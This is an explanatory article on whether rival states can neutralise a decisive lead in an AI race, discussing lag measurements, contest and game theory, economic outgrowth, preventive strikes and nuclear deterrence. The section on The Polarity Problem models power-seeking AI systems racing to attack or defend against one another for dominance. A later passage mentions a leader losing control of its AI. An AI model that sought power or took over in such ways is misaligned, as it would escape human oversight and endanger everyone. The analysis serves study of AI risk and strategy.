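# Whether rivals can neutralise a decisive lead in an AI race

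## What a decisive lead is and what rivals can do about it

A decisive lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is one large enough for the state or company that holds it to dominate everyone else. The usual term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Mateusz, who wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis, the argument that the United States should race for such a lead became prominent only in 2024. In its report for that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Mateusz objects that the case for racing is straightforward only if the rest of the world does not react. Other countries probably would react, but it is an open question whether they could neutralise the lead.

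Suppose that state A has the most capable AI and three rivals trail it. B needs three months to reach what A has today, C needs six and D needs nine. B has good engineers and a fair number of chips. C has a smaller AI industry, but its factories make machines that A needs to build more chips. D copies or buys most of its AI and has nuclear weapons. A has threatened nobody, but its AI systems now do much of the work of designing their successors. B, C and D must each decide what to do before the next system is ready.

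Lags of three and six months are realistic. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with the best closed models on public sale. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the level the best closed models had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These are lags between developers, and Amazon is in the same country as the leader, so they are only a rough guide to the lag between states.

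### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. Superintelligence far exceeds the best people at that work. Some writers define AGI more strictly than others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and to be able to pursue complex goals on its own for long periods. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% using the kinds of tests psychologists give people.

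In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same about his company's GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that any AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage would be the finishing line of an AI race, whether or not it met someone's definition of AGI.

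### Time, capability and power

People who speak of a lead in AI may mean a lead in time, a lead in capability or the power to dominate.

A lead can be measured in time as the lag, which is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Nobody can observe this in advance, so analysts measure how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. The two figures agree only if the follower takes as long as the leader did to make the same progress. The backward-looking figure also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed. The lag also varies by skill. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models in 2026 at four months for general capability, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher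 Barry, finds a longer lag for cybersecurity. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lags are longer.

How far a follower lags depends partly on how much it gets from the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, training on the outputs of American models and similar channels. They would rather know how large the gap would be if the American companies slowed down than how many months it is now. A follower that relies heavily on the leader might stop gaining ground once the leader stopped advancing.

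A lead in capability is the distance between two systems on the same day. Epoch AI's four months correspond to 8 points on its index of general capability, about the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The leader's own speed links the two numbers:

gap in capability = lag × leader's average rate of progress during the lag

At 2 points a month, a four-month lag is a gap of 8 points. If AI began to speed up its own development and the leader gained 6 points a month, the same lag would be a gap of 24 points. A follower can therefore keep its lag constant and still fall further behind in capability. In Raschka's scores, which use a different index, days of lag already don't convert into points at a fixed rate. Ergo's lag is nearly twice Kimi's, but its gap in score is only about 1.5 times as large (45 points against 31).

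The order among the leading companies changes quickly. On 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index, just behind GPT-6 Astra and a Claude model from Anthropic, which were tied for first. By 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. This single release scored 8 points above Argon, as much as the average gap between open and closed models.

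Bostrom's term is about power. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technology and its other strengths, taken together, would let it achieve "complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) adopts this definition and separates a military route to domination from an economic one, in which a single country comes to produce nearly all of the world's output. (Researchers at RAND use the related term decisive economic advantage for an economic lead that feeds on itself until followers cannot restore the balance in any useful time.)

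The definition sets a high bar, and whether a lead meets it depends on how capable the rivals are. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination may also require safety from every present and future attack, which is much more than the ability to threaten destruction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the dependence on rivals with numbered capability levels. Reaching some level N might give a leader power over everybody below it, including a rival at N − 1. They think it at least as plausible that no single step does this, and that a leader at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. Timing also matters, because the leader has to use its margin while it lasts. In *The Polarity Problem*, which concerns competing AI systems and not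 states, the outcome depends on how fast the first system gains power compared with the lag before the next one appears.

Large advantages have sometimes fallen short. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the side that was stronger by every measure failed to install or keep the government it wanted. The early American monopoly of the atomic bomb is harder to classify. Readers debated it under *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its army and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. A third added that a government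 facing even odds of hegemony and ruin would probably decline the gamble. The United States never tried, so nobody can settle the point, but the exchange shows how much judgement it takes to apply Bostrom's definition to a real case.

### Four ways to respond

Rivals neutralise a lead if they keep the leader from turning it into lasting dominance, even if they don't eliminate the lead. They can try to catch up, deny the leader inputs or markets, damage its programme, or make themselves too dangerous to attack.

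B's obvious course is to catch up by doing its own research, hiring A's engineers, imitating what A publishes or stealing the trained model. Theft is a serious possibility. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally stand at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means a company can hold off the best-resourced states. B can succeed without fully closing the gap, provided it keeps A's lead too small for A to dominate it as both advance.

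C can refuse to sell A its machines, or close its market to A's products. This works if it slows A by more than it slows C and the other rivals, or if A agrees to terms that keep its rivals competitive. C would probably suffer losses too, because no country makes everything it needs. Forethought considers a scenario in which trade suddenly ends and everyone's output falls to a third of its previous level, and notes that a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. Leaders can also withhold goods and market access, and may control more of the resources that matter. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

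Damage ranges from corrupted code to missile strikes. Economists define sabotage as using effort or resources to lower a competitor's performance instead of raising one's own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it plausible that either covert sabotage or a military strike could halt work at a given data centre almost at once. An attack is preventive if the rival strikes because it expects to be weaker later. The natural measure of an attack's success is delay. The attack must set A back by more time than A needs for repairs, and B must use that time to close the gap. Any harm B suffers from A's retaliation counts against the attack's success.

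D may do best to protect itself and leave A's programme alone, which lets A keep its whole lead. Nuclear weapons are the most obvious means of protection, though hidden forces or a population ready for a long resistance may also work. D succeeds if A, even at its most capable, still judges that it would lose more than it gained by attacking or coercing D. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI may make it easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, and these would no longer deter A if it could find and destroy them first. Nuclear weapons also don't stop A from outgrowing D economically.

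When three rivals act at once, their efforts may offset, with each reducing the effect of the others, or compound, with each increasing it. If B and C would each delay A by three months when acting alone, their combined delay would be less than six months if their efforts offset and more than six if they compound.

- Offsetting: together they delay A by four months, because both disable the same data centre.
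- Compounding: together they delay A by ten months, because A could replace either one's supplies but not both.

The benchmark is the sum of the separate effects, here six months. Efforts of different kinds can also offset each other. If C stops all exports of its machines, B loses access to them along with A, which sets back B's attempt to catch up.

### Games, equilibria and contests

In game theory, a game is a list of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a small game to present the case for racing, which they then argue against. Two states each choose whether to race for AGI. The first number in each cell is the first state's payoff, and only the ranking of the numbers matters.

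| | Second state does not race | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| **First state does not race** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First state races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the second state holds back, the first gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the second state races, the first gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The first state therefore does better by racing in either case, and the same is true of the second. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is that both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

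Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 to account for the dangers of a hurried race. The equilibrium doesn't change, because 1 is still better than the 0 a state gets when only its rival races. It would change only if the payoff for mutual racing fell below 0. Each state would then prefer to hold back if it expected the other to race, and the game would have two equilibria, each with only one state racing. They mention that the risks might be that bad, but set the possibility aside.

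A table of this kind treats racing as all or nothing. Contest theory lets each player choose how much to spend. In a contest the players spend resources they cannot recover in order to raise their chance of winning a prize, and in the standard version, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a player's chance is its own effort divided by everyone's effort. If the four states spend a, b, c and d, then

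A's chance of winning = a / (a + b + c + d)

Suppose A puts in 6 units of effort, B 2, and C and D 1 each. A's chance is 6/10, or 60%. If B doubles its effort to 4, the total rises to 12 and A's chance falls to 50%. C's and D's chances also fall, from 10% to about 8.3% each, because B competes with them as well as with A. If C then adds 2 units, A's chance drops by about 7 points, from 50% to about 43%. The same 2 units would have lowered A's chance by 10 points if B had not moved first. Under the basic formula, rivals' efforts therefore slightly offset each other, even when no rival means to hinder another.

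How much effort a player should make also depends on how much the others make. If the prize is worth V and a player spends x against a total of y from the others, its expected gain is V·x/(x + y) − x. It does best to raise x until one more unit of effort adds exactly one unit of expected prize, which happens when V·y/(x + y)² = 1. If n equal players all do this, each spends V(n − 1)/n² in equilibrium. With two players, each spends a quarter of the prize, for a total of half. With four, each spends less, three sixteenths of the prize, but the total rises to three quarters.

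Under the formula, somebody always wins the prize. B, C and D may care less about winning than about stopping A from winning. In that case, anything one of them spends against A also benefits the other two, even if they spend nothing. Contest models have to be changed to cover such rivals.

### Four views

Opinion on whether rivals can neutralise a decisive lead falls into four main views.

- A lead in AI becomes impossible to check. AI speeds up both research and economic growth, the front-runner pulls away, and rivals find out too late or lack the means to respond.
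- Copying keeps rivals close. Followers imitate, buy or steal what the leader has had to discover, so no leader gets far enough ahead to dominate.
- Rivals can stop the leader by threat or attack. AI programmes depend on vulnerable equipment, and a state that fears domination has reason to strike or to threaten it.
- A coalition of weaker states can restrain the leader. Together they may control enough trade, inputs and military force to set limits that none of them could set alone.

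People often combine the views about copying and coalitions. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases and then disputes a common position that other projects are always only slightly less powerful than the front-runner and that coalitions make up the difference.

Some people think a leader will keep pulling further ahead, while others think copying will keep rivals close. They disagree largely about whether the gap grows or shrinks once AI does most of the research. They also disagree about how followers will behave, since followers who could catch up may still give up when they see how far behind they are. Those who expect an attack or a coalition to work have to say whether the efforts of several rivals offset or compound, and who would bear the expense and danger. Hindering A is expensive and dangerous for whoever does it, but B, C and D would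 all benefit, so each has some reason to leave the job to the others, which economists call free riding.

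## The case that a lead becomes impossible to check

People who fear an unstoppable leader expect AI to take over the work of improving AI, after which a developer's pace of progress would depend only on how good its best systems were at research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" based on this expectation, which holds that whoever automates AI research first, even with a small lead, will pull away faster and faster until nobody can catch up. In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the Trump administration asks whether AI will bring a second Great Divergence, like the one in which industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and says that it is laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI.

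If its lead kept widening, A could come to dominate B, C and D, either by growing until its economy was far larger than theirs or by using a brief head start to disable them before they could defend themselves.

### How gradual progress could produce a decisive lead

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 post for AI Impacts that one laboratory could gain a decisive lead without a sudden leap. He accepted, for the sake of argument, the researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he saw at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it wanted one.

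Kokotajlo imagined rating countries' ability to make war the way Elo ratings measure chess players' skill. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. Several times in the past 300 years, he argued, the strongest state would have been at least 400 points ahead of the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships soon made those steamships obsolete too. If a 30-year lead was enough to conquer the world then, a 3-year lead would be enough if technology advanced 10 times faster, and a lead of less than four months would be enough if it advanced 100 times faster.

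He used a simple model to explain how anyone could get that far ahead. Each project makes discoveries and either publishes them for everyone to use or hoards them for itself. The leader is the project with the largest hoard. It can also use everything the others publish, so it doesn't have to discover more than the rest of the world combined. Since it has slightly more to build on than the runner-up, it discovers slightly more, and its hoard grows faster.

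Kokotajlo doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research, because leaks and spying would still depend on people and institutions working at their old pace. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial techniques at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project. A project also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive if investors or a government covered several years of losses.

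Kokotajlo himself later pointed out a flaw in the model, which measures the lead in discoveries while his historical argument measures it in years. Suppose A has hoarded 300 discoveries and B makes 100 a year, so B is three years behind. If AI raises everyone's pace tenfold, B makes 1,000 a year and the same hoard puts it less than four months behind. To stay three years ahead, A would need a hoard of 3,000. Faster progress therefore shortens both the lead A needs and the lead it has, here by the same factor, so A is no closer to domination than before. A gains only if its hoard grows by a larger factor than the general pace, perhaps because it does a large share of the important research itself, or because copying speeds up less than discovery.

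His scenario also overstates the leader's advantage. The front-runner starts a year ahead, and leaks and sales cut this to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months is worth only 5 to 50 years, and reaching his 30-year mark would take a speed-up of at least 60 times. For the 93-day lag that Raschka measured for the best open-weight model, reaching it would take a speed-up of nearly 120 times. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely unless people agree to slow down. That is a tenfold speed-up, although MacAskill and Moorhouse think much larger ones are possible.

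The comparison across time is also shaky. One of Kokotajlo's examples is Germany in 1939 fighting the world of 1910, but Germany in 1939 relied on supplies and trade links that the world of 1910 could not have provided.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In August 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought suggested that a leader could dominate without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm, simply by outgrowing everyone else. Economies have recently grown at a roughly exponential rate, with output doubling about every 30 years. When countries all grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes don't change. Davidson expects AGI to alter this, because a country could spend its output on making more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, and those workers would produce still more output. The growth rate would itself rise as the economy grew. This is called superexponential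 growth, and Davidson illustrates it with the formula

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is output at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly size feeds growth. At any moment the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Let k be 0.001 and count time in years. A starts with an output of 40, and B, C and D with 20 each. A initially grows at 4% a year and each rival at 2%. By year 15, A's output is 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100, while each rival's is 20/(1 − 0.3) = 28.6. A's share of world output has risen from 40% to 54%. If B, C and D instead trade so freely that they grow as a single economy with a starting output of 60, their combined output by year 15 is 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600, and A's share falls to 14%.

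| Year | A's output | Rivals' total, growing separately | A's share | Rivals' total, as one bloc | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 40% | 60 | 40% |
| 5 | 50 | 67 | 43% | 86 | 37% |
| 10 | 67 | 75 | 47% | 150 | 31% |
| 15 | 100 | 86 | 54% | 600 | 14% |

When the rivals grow separately, B stays 25 years behind A. It reaches A's starting output of 40 in year 25, and A's year-15 output of 100 in year 40. The gap in output still widens, just as a gap in capability can. At 3% growth, a 14-year lead makes the leader's economy only about 50% larger. If output doubled every two years, the same lead would amount to seven doublings, and the leader would produce 128 times as much. Davidson's argument therefore requires output to double every couple of years at some point. He thinks machines and AI labour could eventually double in weeks.

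Davidson sets his threshold at one half to answer the objection that the leader's rivals could trade with one another. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded freely with one another, their combined economy would outgrow it. A leader with more than half is larger than any bloc the others could form, so it wins whatever they do. For instance, if A had 55 units and the others formed a bloc with 45, A's share would be 69% in year 15 and 96% in year 18.

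He considers it plausible that AI could raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold around the Industrial Revolution, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70% of the total. This precedent is weak, since Britain's rise took some four centuries and ended at about 8%. But the United States and its allies together already produce slightly more than half, so an American-led bloc could meet the condition today.

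The threshold is exactly one half only when k is the same for everyone. Suppose A's better AI raises its k to 0.002. Its 40 units would grow at 8% a year at first, compared with 6% for the united bloc of 60, so A would outgrow the bloc despite starting with less than half. With that advantage, any starting share above a third would be enough. Diffusion raises the threshold, because followers grow faster when they can copy what the leader had to discover. Davidson regards diffusion as the most serious objection to his argument.

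Another difficulty is that no country is self-sufficient. To make advanced chips without trade, the United States would have to rediscover everything that the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could withstand losing trade for a while. He adds that it could also decouple gradually, or threaten to stop trading unless it got terms that preserved its lead. He expects the loss to be brief because an economy that doubles every week would soon recover the lost output.

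In his formula, an economy cut to a third of its size grows a third as fast, and everything afterwards takes three times as long. That is a minor delay if output is already doubling every week, but a long one if the leader breaks off trade early. He also assumes that the loss of trade hurts everyone about equally. Suppose instead that A has 60 units out of 100 and loses four fifths of its output because it can no longer buy C's machines, while the others lose half of theirs. A is left with 12 units and the others with 20, so A no longer has the larger economy. A country like C could therefore matter much more than one would expect from its share of output.

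Outgrowing the world might also set a dangerous precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Fifty-one form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson gives several reasons why people might join anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology that no smaller faction could rally around, or use AI to make promises they could not break. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from splitting off. He finds the reasons based on ideology and government the most convincing, but an alliance of independent states has no common government, so it would have to rely on ideology or binding promises.

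Growth of this kind would stop once the leader reached the limits of technology, and the others would then catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the solar system's resources and keep its advantage even after everyone else had equally good technology. He leaves open whether a country with only 60% of output could take more than 90% of the resources, which it might do if being first allowed it to keep the others out.

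Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and enough time to build more capital (factories, machines and robots) than everyone else owns. He values everyone else's capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson expects capital to take about a year to double just after AGI arrives, which would be far too slow. He later decided that the relevant period comes after AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, when capital might double faster. He still thinks a company is unlikely to succeed, partly because its government would have strong reasons to intervene.

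The argument depends on growth accelerating, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate it much. AI researchers are more inclined to expect rapid change. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they affect the economy. A tenfold increase in discoveries might therefore produce a much smaller increase in output.

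Even if growth does accelerate, rivals would have time to react. In the example above, A needs about twelve and a half years to get from 40% of world output to half, and its rivals could see this happening. Until A reached half, they could still form a bloc that would outgrow it. After that, a bloc would come too late, and they would need another way to stop A, such as an attack. Davidson deliberately leaves out the possible use of force.

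### Striking first

A leader that wanted to give its rivals less time could attack them. According to an article in Lawfare, a country with AGI could set the equivalent of 100 million Alan Turings to work on breaching its adversaries' cyber defences. It might then expect to defeat every other country, which would give it a reason to attack before any of them built AGI too.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned this kind of reasoning into the Lag-Attack-Defense model in *The Polarity Problem*. They had in mind AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the same arithmetic can describe states that control such systems. The model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

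- Takeoff time runs from the creation of an AGI until it is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

An attack permanently disables a target that has not completed its defence, and fails against one that has. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader attacks after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The follower is safe after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. The model gives both sides the same takeoff time, which cancels out, so the leader wins if

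attack time < lag + defence time

If B is three months behind A and needs another two months to build a defence, A wins with any attack it can prepare in less than five months. To survive, B must build its defence at least three months faster than A can prepare its attack.

The speed of takeoff has no effect in the model, but Bostrom thinks the shape of the process matters. In his example, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss, a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and a follower is six months behind. It takes nine months to reach the stage where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, while the follower doesn't reach that stage until month 15. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage. The model's result is different because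 it rests on the assumption that a completed defence holds however capable the attacker is. If a superintelligence could break through defences that a weaker AI had built, the shape of takeoff would matter.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. For a case in which the lag is probably months while attack and defence take days, they put the probability of this at 92%. In the other 8%, the attack takes longest, but the leader could still win if it takes less time than the lag and the defence combined. The leader's chance of winning is therefore at least 92%.

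They also calculate two cases in which each time follows a bell curve. With an average lag of 60, an average attack time of 6 and an average defence time of 3, the leader is almost certain to win. With an average lag of 15, an average attack time of 30 and the same average defence time, its chance is about 0.3%. That chance depends heavily on the attack time. Cutting the average attack time from 30 to 18, with everything else unchanged, would raise the leader's chance to 50%, and cutting it to 10 would raise it to 97%.

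Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think, based on cybersecurity, that attacks may be quicker than defences. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 99% chance that the attacker has found a flaw the defender hasn't fixed. The advantage may pass to the defender as both sides spend more, because a defender that fixes nearly every flaw leaves the attacker few to exploit. The lag between one project and the next is shorter when many projects are competing, but it could be long if one project makes a sudden jump.

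### Whether the leader would attack

A leader that could win might still decide against attacking. In a more elaborate version of the model, the leader weighs its chance of success, p, against the value it places on a successful attack (V), a failed attack (F) and no attack (N). It attacks if

p × V + (1 − p) × F > N

If A values victory at 100, leaving its rivals alone at 60 and a failed attack at 50, it should attack if it thinks its chance of success is above 20%. If failure would bring nuclear retaliation, which A values at −1,000, it should attack only if it thinks its chance is above 96%. If A estimated its chance at 92%, it would attack in the first case but not in the second.

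Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a leader would almost always attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of valuable trade. Followers would almost always defend themselves, because a follower attacked without a defence would lose everything. A follower could also attack, but would succeed only if the lag plus its attack time were shorter than the leader's defence time. With a lag of three months and an attack time of four, the follower could succeed only if the leader needed more than seven months to build a defence. This condition applies only to attacks that require the follower to have AI as advanced as the leader's, so it doesn't apply to firing missiles at a data centre.

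The model also rules out bargaining. War is costly, so both sides would normally do better with a deal that reflected their relative strength. The political scientist James Fearon argued that they might still fight if each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or if neither can trust the other to keep its word. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect both conditions to hold. Even if B made every concession A asked for, A could attack a month later from a stronger position. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a deal might last if A had a lot to gain from continued trade, which would make it more likely that several powers survived.

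### Doubt about who leads, and several defenders

The leader's prospects get worse if it can't be sure that it is ahead. Suppose an attack takes four months and a defence takes three, and A thinks it is equally likely to be six months ahead of B or six months behind. If A is ahead, its attack succeeds, because B can't have a defence ready for nine months. If A is behind and B has chosen to defend itself, the attack fails. Attacking is therefore less attractive to A than if it knew it was ahead, since its chance of success against a B that defends itself falls from certainty to one half. A also has more reason to defend itself, because B may be the real leader and attack while A has no defence.

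Doubts of this kind are realistic, because leading AI companies overtook one another within weeks in the autumn of 2026, and a state cannot easily find out what its rivals have kept private. Rendall and colleagues agree that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, but they worry that two governments could each conclude that they would probably win, and go to war. A government would probably be cautious if it knew how little it knew, but not if it was wrongly confident.

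Extra defenders also help, because to be left as the only power, the leader has to attack every rival before that rival's defence is ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect each attack to take longer when there are more rivals, because the leader must divide its resources. Suppose B, C and D lag A by three, six and nine months, each needs three months to build a defence, and A needs five months to prepare an attack on any one of them. Counting from when A can start planning, their defences will be ready in months 6, 9 and 12. A could defeat any of the three if that were its only rival. But if A has to prepare its attacks one at a time, they come in months 5, 10 and 15, and the third is too late against any of them.

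Even if A could attack all three at once, a 90% chance of success against each would give it only a 73% chance of defeating them all, assuming the three outcomes were independent. But if B, C and D used the same software, one flaw could expose all three, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect variety among AI systems to protect them. Each additional rival is also another potential attacker, which gives every player more reason to defend itself, since the model assumes that a completed defence works against everybody.

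Survival may not be enough to neutralise the lead, however. If D were the only rival left, A might dominate it unless D had something A still feared, such as nuclear weapons.

### How long an attack would take

Nuclear weapons are a defence that is already in place. In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued that AI's power to give one state total dominance will remain limited as long as that state's adversaries can retaliate after a nuclear attack. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, D has completed its defence before A begins, so no attack is fast enough. A would first have to make D's weapons useless.

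Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could let a country neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent by the mid-2030s. The leader would have to find and destroy its rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos before the rival could fire, then intercept any missiles that survived. This might take a dense network of radar satellites, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Pimpale thinks cost has been the main obstacle, and that AI could remove much of that cost by automating engineering. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the leader spends $10 on interceptors for every $1 its rival spends on missiles. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the leader spends only 10 cents for every $1.

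Building and launching all this would probably take years, even if engineering were cheap. If A needed three years and D lagged by nine months, D would reach A's current level of AI with 27 months left to build new defences. Attack times of a few days, like those in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, are more plausible for a cyberattack than for disarming a nuclear power.

The attack time would change while A was building. D could add silos, submarines and mobile launchers, and A would then have to build more before it could be confident of destroying them all, though its improving AI would speed up that work. Pimpale expects D to lose this competition eventually if each new silo costs more than the missiles or interceptors A needs to defeat it. Fearon disagrees. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could frustrate attempts to find submarines or build a perfect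 missile shield, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Nobody has built such a system, so the disagreement is mostly about what is physically possible and how much it would cost.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, like Davidson's, has no outside intervention, so D's allies cannot help it and nobody can interrupt A's preparations. A real building programme would be hard to hide, since anyone with a telescope can track large satellites. Pimpale suggests that a threatened state could disrupt A's supply chain or sabotage its training runs, but only before A had trained AI that could do the engineering. D could also use the time to copy A's AI. If it obtained AI as good as A's after nine months, its own engineering costs would fall too, and A could lose its price advantage long before launching the last interceptor.

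## The case that copying keeps rivals close

A would need months or years to outgrow the world or disarm a nuclear power, and B, C and D could spend that time copying A's AI. Copying usually takes fewer resources than discovery, because a follower already knows which approach works. Davidson notes that Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technologies that already existed.

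Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same idea to argue that the winner of a race to AGI might not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Because computing power and data bring diminishing returns, they argue, it is harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. Suppose each new level of capability takes ten times as much computing power as the last. If A has seven times as much computing power as B, it is only about 0.85 of a level ahead, and its lead doesn't grow if both expand at the same rate. B may be even closer, because it can also learn from A's models.

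A small gap protects B only if A has to be many levels ahead to dominate. In support of the possibility that A needs such a lead, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that a country could quickly turn progress in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics is advancing too slowly for AI to mass-produce them soon. A would therefore have to stay ahead until its factories had built those weapons.

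Even a lead of many levels could disappear overnight if B stole A's trained model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a huge lead is unlikely as long as AI companies can't keep the best-resourced states out of their systems and the thief is skilled enough to run and improve the model it steals.

For these reasons they lower the payoff for racing alone in their game from 4 to 3, which is what each state gets if neither races. A state that expects its rival to hold back now gains nothing by racing, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile because racing still never leaves a state worse off, and a state that races gets 1 instead of 0 if its rival races too.

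The argument is weakest if AI speeds up its own development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that each system might then find better algorithms for training the next, which could open up a large lead despite diminishing returns. They reply that a leader moving so fast might lose control of its AI. Losing control would deprive the leader of its advantage, but it wouldn't help a rival catch up, and it could be disastrous for both.

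### How followers copy and what they still lack

Publication is the easiest way for knowledge to spread, and even an announcement can reveal a lot. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it included a graph showing how performance rose as the model used more computing power on each problem. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, after copying and improving on American training techniques. A follower that reads about a result still needs computing power to run the experiments that fill in the missing details.

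A follower can also learn from the leader's products. In distillation, it sends the leader's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It can do this through an API, the connection that lets customers' software use the model. The answers save the follower much of the work of producing good training examples. But it can copy only models that the leader sells, and it needs a strong model to start from and enough chips to train it.

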